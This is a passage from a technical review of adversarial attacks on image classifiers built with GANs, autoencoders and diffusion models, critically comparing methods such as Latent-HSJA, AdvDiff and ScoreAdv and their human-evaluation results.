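where p_i is the change that the attacker chooses, σ_i holds the usual spread of each activation, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The scaling makes a change of a given size matter about equally for every activation. The attacker can also change the latent vector, which is all that Song and colleagues' search does.

Gradient descent adjusts all the changes together until the classifier gives a wrong label chosen in advance. A limit c on their combined size starts at 1 and grows after each step by the rule

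c_new = 1.03c + 0.1

so it passes 4 after 18 steps and 36 after 75. A small change that works therefore has a chance to turn up before the search allows a larger one. One image typically took on the order of 100 steps and a minute on a single graphics processor.

The early layers control coarse features such as the shape of a building, and the late ones control fine texture. In one example where all layers could be changed, an image of a volcano gained a darker sky, an eruption of lava and a rocky outcrop in the foreground. The classifier labeled the result "goldfish", though people would still call it a volcano.

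Changes this large can easily alter what an image shows, so five people voted on each image. They first judged the unaltered images, keeping only those that showed the intended class. On average they rejected 53 of 192, or 28 percent, even though the classifier had given all of them the intended label. The votes were also noisy. For one classifier, judges rejected 69 of 164 unaltered images in one experiment and 43 of 166 in another, although both experiments used nearly the same images.

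When the attack could change every layer, it fooled each of four classifiers on more than 80 percent of the starting images that judges had accepted, without altering the class. Only the judges who had accepted a starting image voted on its altered version, which probably favoured the attack. Without people to remove the bad starting images, the share would be nearer 58 percent (0.72 × 0.80). The fine-tuned BigGAN had no such filter, so many of its images may not have shown the intended class even before the attack.

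The experiment also compared two ordinary classifiers with two ResNet50 networks adversarially trained on pixel attacks. The table gives the average size of the change that produced the chosen wrong label. A larger number means the classifier was harder to fool.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained on ℓ2 attacks | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
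| ResNet50, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Adversarial training helped a great deal against changes in the last six layers but made the classifiers easier to fool with changes in the first six. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a network trained on pixel attacks learns to ignore fine texture and rely more on coarse features, which the early layers control. On MNIST, adversarial training neither helped nor hurt against coarse changes.

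The sizes are not true minimums. A search over all the layers can make any change that a search over the middle six can, so the smallest successful change in the first column should never be larger than the one in the third. For three of the four classifiers it is more than 50% larger, so the search evidently misses smaller changes when it has more layers to adjust. This probably can't explain a gap as wide as the one in the first-six column, about 30 against about 90.

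### Finding faults on purpose

In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) turned the method into a test for classifiers, again using a BigGAN trained on ImageNet. They deliberately trained classifiers to rely on irrelevant features, such as telling a palace from a castle by whether the sky was clear. They then changed activations in the first six of the generator's 18 layers until the classifier gave the other label, and looked at what had changed in the image. Each test took 0.8 minutes on average.

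The sky changed in the direction that revealed the classifier's reliance on it in 67 percent of the tests that changed the label from palace to castle, and in 73 percent of those that changed it from castle to palace. The corresponding figures were 94 and 88 percent for a classifier that distinguished alps from volcanoes by how vivid the colours were, but only 15 and 16 percent for one that distinguished mugs from cups by which side the handle was on. The lower figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often handles switch sides when the classifier doesn't rely on handle position.

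The generator limits which faults the test can find. One classifier had learned to call a fruit an orange if it had leaves and a lemon if it did not. The test removed leaves from 69 percent of the oranges but added them to only 11 percent of the lemons. Dunn and colleagues think this is because BigGAN rarely generates lemons with leaves. They acknowledge that GANs leave out parts of their training data, but argue that a test generator needs to cover only enough of it to reveal some faults.

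Dunn and colleagues also ran tests made for EfficientNet-B4 on the two adversarially trained ResNet50s. These networks gave the intended label to 56 and 53 percent of the images altered by pixel attacks, close to their accuracy on ordinary photographs, but to only 27 and 24 percent of the images altered through BigGAN's features. Dunn and colleagues conclude that the two methods expose different faults. That is plausible, but accuracy on the BigGAN images would also be lower if some of them no longer showed the intended class. They assume that about 80 percent of their tests keep their label, but that figure comes from the 2020 study and applies only to starting images people had already accepted.

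### Changing StyleGAN's styles and noise

Activations are awkward to control because a network has so many of them. StyleGAN, a GAN known for sharp pictures of faces, has more convenient inputs. It converts the latent vector into a set of "styles", which control each layer's features, and adds random noise at each layer for details such as the exact position of hairs. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, attacked classifiers by changing the styles s, the noise η, or both:

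s_new = s − ε · sign(∇_s J)

η_new = η − δ · sign(∇_η J)

Here J is the classifier's loss for the wrong class the attacker wants, and ε and δ are fixed step sizes. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every entry moves by the same amount. Fooling the classifier took four to nine steps on average. With ε at 0.004, ten steps can change a style value by at most 0.04.

The generators covered faces from CelebA-HQ and photographs from LSUN, a collection sorted by scene and object. Poursaeed and colleagues used LSUN's ten scene classes and two of its object classes, cars and cats. For the cars and cats, they attacked an Inception network trained on ImageNet. An attacker who only needs errors on a few subjects can therefore target an ImageNet classifier with a generator that covers just those subjects, a tiny part of ImageNet.

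Three crowd workers labelled each of 4,800 altered LSUN images, and their majority vote matched the correct label for 99.2 percent. This is far better than the results for BigGAN, but the task was easier because the workers chose among 12 easily distinguished classes and the attacks made small changes to images from generators that were already good at their subjects. In a second test, workers took 70.8 percent of the style-altered images for real photographs, compared with 74.7 percent of StyleGAN's unaltered ones. The attack therefore reduced realism only slightly, and most of the signs that the images were fake were already in the generator's output.

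### Training on StyleGAN's images

Poursaeed and colleagues then used the images for adversarial training, mixing them in equal numbers with ordinary images. To exclude unrealistic images, they used only those that had fooled the classifier within ten steps. Adversarial training on pixel attacks usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, but here accuracy rose slightly. The table compares this with other kinds of adversarial training they tried.

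| Images added to training | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN attacks | LSUN | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| StyleGAN attacks | CelebA-HQ | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| StyleGAN attacks | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| PGD | LSUN | 88.9% | 81.2% |
| Song and colleagues' search | MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Song and colleagues' search | SVHN | 97.8% | 96.4% |

The number of attack steps does not explain the difference. In the paper's *Supplementary Material*, a weak pixel attack with at most five steps still lowered accuracy on LSUN to 87.8 percent. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the improvement to realism, since StyleGAN keeps its images close to natural photographs. They attribute the losses from Song's images to searching for images on which two classifiers disagree, which they think degrades the pictures. Wrong labels could be another cause, since about one in seven of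 Song's misclassified MNIST digits did not show the intended digit.

The gains are only about half a percentage point, and some of that may come from having more training images. Adding unaltered StyleGAN images would test whether the attack contributed anything.

The training raised the classifier's accuracy on attacked LSUN images from zero to 78.4 percent. This fits with Dunn and colleagues' finding that adversarial training protects against attacks that search through a fixed generator, but not against attacks that keep changing the generator's weights.

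It also gave some protection against attacks that the classifier had not trained on. Poursaeed and colleagues report an average accuracy of 42.1 percent under four such attacks, compared with 36.5 percent for perceptual adversarial training, the best of the other methods. But the two averages cover different attacks, because each leaves out the attack that the method used in training. On the three attacks that neither method had trained on (PGD, spatial distortion and recolouring), the lead shrinks to 3.5 points, with averages of 46.5 and 43.0 percent. The StyleGAN method has a much bigger advantage on ordinary images, where the accuracy of perceptual adversarial training fell to 72.4 percent.

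### Attacks that see only the classifier's decision

All the attacks so far in this section use the classifier's gradient. Companies that sell image recognition online don't give customers gradients, and may return only the most likely label. Na, Ji and Kim (2022) showed in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* that an attacker who sees only that label can still use a pretrained GAN, with a method they call Latent-HSJA.

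The attacker needs two photographs of faces: a source, which the final image should resemble, and a target, which already has the label that the attacker wants. An encoder network finds StyleGAN2 latent vectors w_src and w_trg that roughly reproduce the two faces. The attack then looks for a vector w_adv that solves

minimise ‖w_adv − w_src‖ subject to F(G(w_adv)) = target label

where F returns the classifier's label. It starts at w_trg and moves towards w_src without ever accepting a vector that loses the target label. To choose its moves, it borrows an existing pixel attack called HopSkipJump (HSJA). A binary search finds a point where the label is about to change. Random probes around that point show which directions keep the target label, and their average gives the direction of the next step. Each probe costs one query to the classifier.

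There are 9,216 latent numbers to adjust (18 × 512), compared with 196,608 numbers in the images the classifiers take (256 × 256 pixels in three colours). Searching fewer dimensions helps early on, as the results against a classifier of 307 celebrities show. Face similarity comes from a face-recognition network, and higher is better. LPIPS measures perceptual difference, and lower is better.

| Queries | Similarity, pixel attack | Similarity, Latent-HSJA | LPIPS, pixel attack | LPIPS, Latent-HSJA |
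|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

Latent-HSJA is clearly better than the pixel attack up to 5,000 queries. After that it hardly improves, and by 20,000 the pixel attack is ahead on both measures. Na and colleagues suggest running the latent attack first and then the pixel attack. An earlier unrestricted attack without access to the classifier's internals needed hundreds of thousands of queries.

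The comparison favours Latent-HSJA because it measures distance from the reconstructed source G(w_src) rather than from the real photograph, and so ignores any likeness the encoder loses. The attack success rate is 100 percent by construction, since the search never leaves the target label, so the attack's value depends on whether people would still recognise the source. Na and colleagues did not test this with human judges, and they observed that some results looked wrong even when the latent vectors were close.

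With permission, they also attacked a commercial Clarifai service that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. Five attacks with about 20,000 queries each reached an average similarity of 0.694. The attack on their own classifier reached a higher similarity after 1,000 queries. At the price they quote, 0.1 cents per query, each attack on Clarifai would cost about $20.

The StyleGAN2 generator generates only faces, and the classifiers identified either celebrities or gender. Na and colleagues expect the method to extend to other subjects because GANs can train on many datasets. Extending it to ImageNet would require a generator that works well for all 1,000 classes and an encoder that can reproduce any photograph with that generator.

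### Replacing the GAN

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, name three weaknesses of Latent-HSJA. It depends on a generator for one subject, the encoder's reconstruction loses detail, and the latent space offers too few directions to search. They replace StyleGAN2 with an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, which compresses an image into a shorter vector z and expands it again. Their final image is

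x_final = x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀)

where x₀ is the original photograph and z₀ its compressed version. If z equals z₀, the last two terms cancel and the photograph comes back untouched, so reconstruction errors largely drop out. The same autoencoder worked on ImageNet, on the Places365 scene dataset and on faces, without retraining.

Their answer to the third weakness is less convincing. They prove that the set of all differences G(z) − G(z′) has a dimension of at most 2k, where k is the length of z, and present this as a search space up to twice as large. But z₀ is fixed in any one attack. The available images are the autoencoder's outputs, all shifted by the same amount, so their dimension is still at most k.

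In targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet50, the method reached a structural similarity of 0.960 between the altered and original photographs after 10,000 queries, compared with 0.726 for HopSkipJump (1 means identical). The comparison with Latent-HSJA is less reliable. Khine and colleagues report a similarity of 0.9999 on faces, against 0.811 for Latent-HSJA, but the 0.811 matches a score in the 2022 paper that came from a face-recognition network. They describe their own measure as structural similarity, so the two scores probably don't measure the same thing. The LPIPS scores, where lower is better, are easier to compare. After 10,000 queries on identity, the method scored 0.0029 and Latent-HSJA 0.053. After 1,000 queries on gender, Latent-HSJA did better, with 0.052 against 0.111.

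The new method also differs in that it outputs a real photograph with a small change, which is much closer to a perturbation-based adversarial example than to an image generated from scratch. When any wrong label counted as success, its average ℓ2 change to an ImageNet photograph was 2.4 after 10,000 queries against ResNet50, below the limit of 3 that Dunn and colleagues give as typical for pixel attacks.

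## How GAN attacks compare with diffusion attacks

Khine and colleagues replaced the GAN with an autoencoder. Others have used a diffusion model, a kind of generator that trains more stably. In *AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) compared a diffusion attack with Song and colleagues' latent search and concluded that GANs may not suit this kind of attack.

### Generating images by removing noise

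A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training takes a real image x₀, mixes in random noise ε, and asks a network ε_θ to predict that noise:

x_k = √(ā_k) · x₀ + √(1 − ā_k) · ε

minimise E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_k, k)‖² ]

ā_k falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step k rises, so the last x_k is nearly pure noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. The network minimizes a fixed loss and has no opposing network, so its training doesn't cycle as a GAN's can.

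To draw a chosen class y, the program usually runs the network twice per step, with and without the label, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_k) + w · ( ε_θ(x_k, y) − ε_θ(x_k) )

A larger w ties the image more closely to the label.

### A push at each step

AdvDiff leaves the diffusion model's weights alone. It asks for the intended class y in the usual way, and after each denoising step it moves the result slightly towards a wrong class t:

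x*_(k−1) = x_(k−1) + s σ_k² ∇ log f(t|x_(k−1))

Here f(t|x) is the target classifier's confidence in class t, σ_k is the spread of the random noise in that step, and s sets the strength of the push.

The σ_k² comes from Bayes' rule. An ordinary step draws x_(k−1) from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_k². To favour images that the classifier labels t, the attacker would multiply that distribution by f(t|x). Near μ, log f(t|x) is roughly linear with slope g, and multiplying a normal distribution by e^(g·x) moves its mean to μ + σ_k²g. With s = 1, the push therefore approximates drawing from the images of class y that the classifier mistakes for t. In one dimension, with σ_k = 0.1 and g = 2, the mean moves by 0.02, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

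This is a better justification than most attacks have, but it doesn't rule out label flips. Suppose a generator conditioned on class y produces an image of class t once in a thousand images, and the classifier mislabels real images of y as t equally often. Then even with exact sampling, about half of the images labeled t will actually show t. The classifier also wasn't trained on noisy images, so its guidance has little effect in the early sampling steps, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

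AdvDiff has a second technique. Once an image x₀ is finished, the program changes the noise it started from, x_T, and generates again:

x_T,new = x_T + a σ̄_T² ∇ log f(t|x₀)

where σ̄_T² is the variance of the noise at the last step and a sets the strength. On ImageNet it does this for five rounds of 200 steps each. The derivation is much weaker here, because it uses a straight-line approximation around the finished image to describe the classifier's answer on pure noise, which is nowhere near that image.

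### The argument about latent vectors

A GAN's generator trains on latent vectors drawn from a normal distribution. Dai and colleagues argue that an attack, by shifting those vectors along the classifier's gradient, gives the generator inputs it never trained on, which makes the images worse. They add that a GAN represents a whole image with a short vector, so the image is very sensitive to small shifts. A shift meant to fool the classifier may then change the image's content and its true label. A diffusion attack spreads its shifts over many steps, and later denoising can repair some of the damage.

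An attacker can limit the first problem by penalizing unusual latent vectors, as Kotuliak and colleagues did. The problem doesn't apply to Dunn and colleagues' generators, which receive ordinary latent vectors because the attack fine-tunes the generator's weights instead.

Diffusion attacks can also push a model outside the conditions it was trained on. The denoising network never trained on images shifted by a classifier's gradient, and AdvDiff's second technique moves the starting noise away from its normal distribution, much as a GAN search does. Dai and colleagues report that more rounds of this second technique lower image quality. With s or a raised to 10, AdvDiff produced noisy textures or pure noise. Its advantage over GAN attacks is that each push can be small, but this is a difference of degree and has to be measured.

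### The ImageNet comparison

For ImageNet, Dai and colleagues used BigGAN for the latent search and a latent diffusion model, which denoises compressed images, for AdvDiff. They attacked ResNet50 and then tested the resulting images on other classifiers. Where the table has an arrow, the first number is for the generator's ordinary images and the second is for its adversarial ones.

| | BigGAN search | AdvDiff, chosen wrong class | AdvDiff, any wrong class |
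|---|---|---|---|
| Success against ResNet50 | 96.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| FID | 19.3 → 25.4 | 12.3 → 16.2 | 12.3 → 22.8 |
| IS | 250 → 129 | 386 → 344 | 386 → 221 |
| Precision | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.85 |
| Recall | 0.21 → 0.35 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Seconds per image | 11.2 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Success against ResNet-152 | 30.8% | 20.5% | 52.0% |
| Success against Inception v3 | 35.3% | 14.9% | 42.7% |
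| Success against ViT-B | 30.1% | 17.8% | 36.0% |

All the success rates are automatic counts that take the intended label as the true one.

AdvDiff's images have a better FID than the GAN attack's, but its diffusion model's ordinary images also have a better FID than the GAN's. Each attack raises FID by about 32 percent over the ordinary images from its own generator. The same GAN attack on SAGAN, an older and weaker GAN, raised it by only 26 percent. By this measure, AdvDiff's lead comes from its diffusion model, and its attack degrades image quality no less than the GAN attack does.

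An attack that also fools Inception lowers its own IS, and Dai and colleagues note that the effect is large. This complicates the IS comparison, which seems to favour AdvDiff much more clearly, with a fall of 11 percent against 48 percent for BigGAN. The AdvDiff version with the 11 percent fall was the one that fooled Inception v3 least often. The other version fooled it even more often than the BigGAN images did, and its IS fell by 43 percent.

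That second version may be the fairer comparison. In their account of GAN attacks, the search simply makes the classifier doubt the intended class, without choosing a wrong one. If they ran the BigGAN search this way, its counterpart is the AdvDiff version that accepts any mistake, and that version raised the FID by 85 percent. It transferred better than the GAN attack, while the version with the better images transferred worse to all three classifiers in the table. Neither version beats the GAN search clearly on both counts. (The version with a chosen class did beat the search on some other targets, including BEiT, a transformer, by 78.8 to 69.4 percent.)

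Higher transfer can also result from worse images, because an image that no longer shows its intended class will "fool" every competent classifier. SAGAN, the weakest generator, had the higher success rate of the two GANs against ResNet50, at 99.3 percent, as one would expect if badly drawn images counted as successes.

Dai and colleagues read BigGAN's lower precision and higher recall as signs of distorted images and flipped labels. Neither measure uses labels, so the changes may have another cause. BigGAN's ordinary samples had a recall of 0.21 and an IS of 250, which suggests that they were generated with strong truncation, a setting that improves quality but reduces variety. A search that moves latent vectors out of the truncated range would partly reverse this effect, lowering precision and raising recall even if no labels changed. On SAGAN, the search raised both precision and recall.

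Some of the other measurements compare each image with a reference, presumably the image the generator would have made without the attack. AdvDiff's images had a structural similarity of 0.96 to their references, while BigGAN's had only 0.32. The two attacks scored similarly on two quality measures that need no reference, with 18.1 and 19.4 on one (lower is better) and 82.1 and 80.3 on the other (higher is better). The GAN attack therefore changed its images far more without lowering their quality much. These larger changes leave more room for label flips. AdvDiff's images hardly differ from ordinary generated ones, which makes the method close to a perturbation attack on synthetic photographs.

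The GAN search may also have been at a disadvantage because it lacked an auxiliary classifier. Song and colleagues used one to discourage flips on datasets harder than MNIST, but neither BigGAN nor SAGAN is trained with one, and Dai and colleagues don't mention adding one. Their comparison also leaves out adversarially fine-tuned GANs, whose images might have looked worse, given how badly fine-tuning damaged BigGAN's, but which would have been much faster once trained. It also omits the attack that changed BigGAN's inner features, which is the one with human votes on ImageNet labels. All of these attacks use a GAN from 2018, and GANs have since reached FIDs near 2.

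Two older diffusion attacks in the same comparison are perhaps the best evidence that the choice of generator isn't what matters most. AdvDiffuser, which adds PGD steps to the denoising process, had an FID of 26.8 and a precision of 0.70, both worse than the BigGAN search, and took 38.6 seconds per image. DiffAttack, which optimises the compressed version of an image, had an FID of 20.5 and a precision of 0.83. Diffusion attacks produced better images than the GAN search only when they steered the diffusion model carefully.

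AdvDiff held up fairly well against adversarial training. Dai and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on 1,000 AdvDiff images per digit, and its accuracy under the attack rose from 7.9 to about 32 percent. Dunn and colleagues stopped the GAN search with adversarial training, but they used far more images, so training on more images might also stop AdvDiff.

### Attacks since AdvDiff

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, kept AdvDiff's push and added a real photograph as a guide. A saliency map m marks the parts of the photograph that the classifier relies on to recognise the class. At each step, the program blends in those parts, with a matching amount of noise:

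x_(k−1) = (1 − m) ⊙ x*_(k−1) + m ⊙ x_ref,(k−1)

where x_ref,(k−1) is the noisy photograph and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The most recognisable part of the object then comes largely from a real picture, which should make flips rarer. The result is no longer an image made from scratch.

ScoreAdv fooled ResNet50 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 92.1 percent for AdvDiff. On average, 51.2 percent of its attacks transferred to nine other classifiers, compared with 49.7 percent for AdvDiff. ScoreAdv's FID of 44.9 was the best in the paper's main comparison of image quality, just ahead of AdvDiffuser's 45.4, but that comparison includes no human judges and leaves out both AdvDiff and GAN attacks.

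These numbers differ from one paper to another. In Huang and Tang's tests, 47.2 percent of AdvDiff's attacks on ResNet50 transferred to Inception v3. In AdvDiff's own paper, the figure was 14.9 or 42.7 percent, depending on the version. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, lowered AdvDiff's success rate by 20 percentage points in one paper and by 58 in the other.

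Huang and Tang also compare ScoreAdv with three newer diffusion attacks. All four fooled ResNet50 at least 96 percent of the time, and AdvAD did slightly better than ScoreAdv (98.6 percent) while staying closer to the original photographs. The attacks differed most in transfer to ViT-B, where ScoreAdv reached 40.1 percent and the others between 6.6 and 17.2 percent. An attack that combines several older perturbation methods reached 44.8 percent, but its changes were more visible.

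ScoreAdv's images transfer suspiciously well between face recognition networks. With one set of faces, they fooled the network they were made for 98.9 percent of the time and a different network 97.5 percent of the time, while no other attack exceeded 24 percent on that second network. ScoreAdv works here by making a face resemble a chosen person's. If the face really does look like that person, both networks are right to match them, and the attack has produced a label flip.

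*Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion attack to make picture puzzles that people can solve but bots can't. If a picture no longer showed its intended class, a person who answered correctly would fail the test. Du and colleagues found that one-word prompts often produced the wrong picture, so they first have a language model expand each class name into a sentence such as "A goldfish swims in the bowl". They report a success rate of about 99.4 percent against a classifier that the attack had no access to.

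The same idea works beyond photographs. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) attacked networks that label each pixel of a laser scan as a category such as road, car or building. The attack starts guiding the generation halfway through denoising, when the scene has taken shape. At medium strength, it cut the overlap between predicted and intended regions by 46.8 percent for the target network and 40.1 percent for a second network. The scans stayed about as close to real ones as the generator's ordinary output, with a Fréchet distance of 108.6 compared with 106.9.

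Bouras and colleagues emphasise that their attack transfers better than a very weak perturbation attack. A somewhat stronger perturbation attack, which changed each value by at most 0.016, did better on every measure, with drops of 91.6 and 60.0 percent and a distance of 107.8. The intended labels are also questionable. Before any attack, the two networks' predictions overlapped the intended regions by only 9 and 19 percent on average, well below their scores on real scans. If the attack makes the generator leave out a car, the network's score falls because it doesn't find the car. Bouras and colleagues did not include a GAN baseline or have people check the labels.

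### What people see

In SCOOTER, the framework by Fazlija and colleagues, people rate attack images and real photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack passes if the average rating of its images is within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs.

Online participants first passed a colour-vision test and a check that they could pick out edited pictures. Each then rated 50 real photographs, 50 adversarial images from one attack, and six attention checks. The main study had 346 participants and six attacks, three that recolour a photograph and three that use diffusion models. Another 50 people rated a seventh attack designed for transfer. The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so small changes would not be enough to fool it.

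| Attack | Method | Fooled the classifier | Mean rating, adversarial | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | transfer | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 |

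Every attack failed, because even the smallest ratings gap between real and adversarial images was 1.0 points, five times the allowance. Diffusion attacks did somewhat better than most of the recolouring attacks, but SemanticAdv, which only shifts a photograph's hue and saturation, got higher ratings than two of the three diffusion attacks.

SCOOTER did not test AdvDiff or any GAN attack, so its results don't show which kind of generator fools people better. It also did not collect judgments of what the images showed, so it has no count of flipped labels. ACA may well have flipped some, since Fazlija and colleagues describe its output as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. ACA also transferred best, cutting the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 98.9 to 26.6 percent, but some of those errors may well have occurred because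 the image no longer clearly showed the original object.

The study weakens the kind of evidence that AdvDiff's comparison relies on. Natural Color Fool had the lowest ratings from people but the best Fréchet distance, 147, while AdvPP had the highest ratings of the six main attacks but the worst distance, 1,865. Sample size may explain part of this reversal, because Fréchet distances come out too high on small samples, and AdvPP succeeded on only 241 photographs, compared with more than 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. But scores computed image by image also did poorly. The best of 15 such scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.46 for SemanticAdv and below 0.3 for the other five attacks.

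### Removing the images that people reject

SCOOTER reports average ratings, not the share of images that people took for real, but the average limits how large that share can be. If a fraction p of the ratings are "probably real" (+1) or higher, the average is lowest when those ratings are all +1 and the rest are all −2. The average is therefore at least 3p − 2, so p is at most (average + 2)/3.

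Natural Color Fool fools the classifier on 922 of 1,000 photographs. Its images have an average rating of −1.69, so at most 10.4 percent of the ratings can be on the "real" side, and a randomly chosen viewer would accept no more than about 96 of the 922. Counting only those images lowers the success rate from 92 percent to under 10 percent. The same calculation reduces DiffAttack's successes from 452 to at most 93 and ACA's from 428 to at most 121, the highest limit among the seven attacks. AdvPP's images are more convincing, but it has only 81 successes, of which at most 40 would remain.

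Many of the accepted images could still show the wrong class. The only direct comparison here of GAN and diffusion attacks on this problem is a small MNIST study by Dai and colleagues. Twenty people each looked at 50 digits from each attack and marked those whose label had flipped. They reported a flip in 425 of 1,000 judgements for the GAN search and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff, the diffusion attack. These rates are rough because there were only 50 digits per attack, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

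Against an adversarially trained LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, the GAN search succeeded 79.4 percent of the time and AdvDiff 88.6 percent. If the flip rates hold for this classifier, 1,000 attempts work out as follows:

| | GAN search | AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's answer differs from the intended label | 794 | 886 |
| Flipped, according to the participants | 337 | 90 |
| Left after removing flips | 457 | 796 |

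AdvDiff's lead grows from 9 points to 34. This is stronger evidence for diffusion than anything in the ImageNet comparison, but it depends on how well the GAN search was set up. In Song and colleagues' study, workers confirmed 85.2 percent of the digits made against an adversarially trained network. At that rate, 676 of the 794 would remain, and AdvDiff's lead would be 12 points.

The closest available human judgments for BigGAN on ImageNet come from the study that changed its inner features, where judges rejected 28 percent of the generator's unaltered images. The BigGAN search succeeded 968 times per 1,000. If the same share of those successes were bad from the start, about 697 would be left, and any damage from the search would reduce that number further. AdvDiff would fall to the same level if people rejected 30 percent of its images, but its authors did not measure the rejection rate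 on ImageNet.
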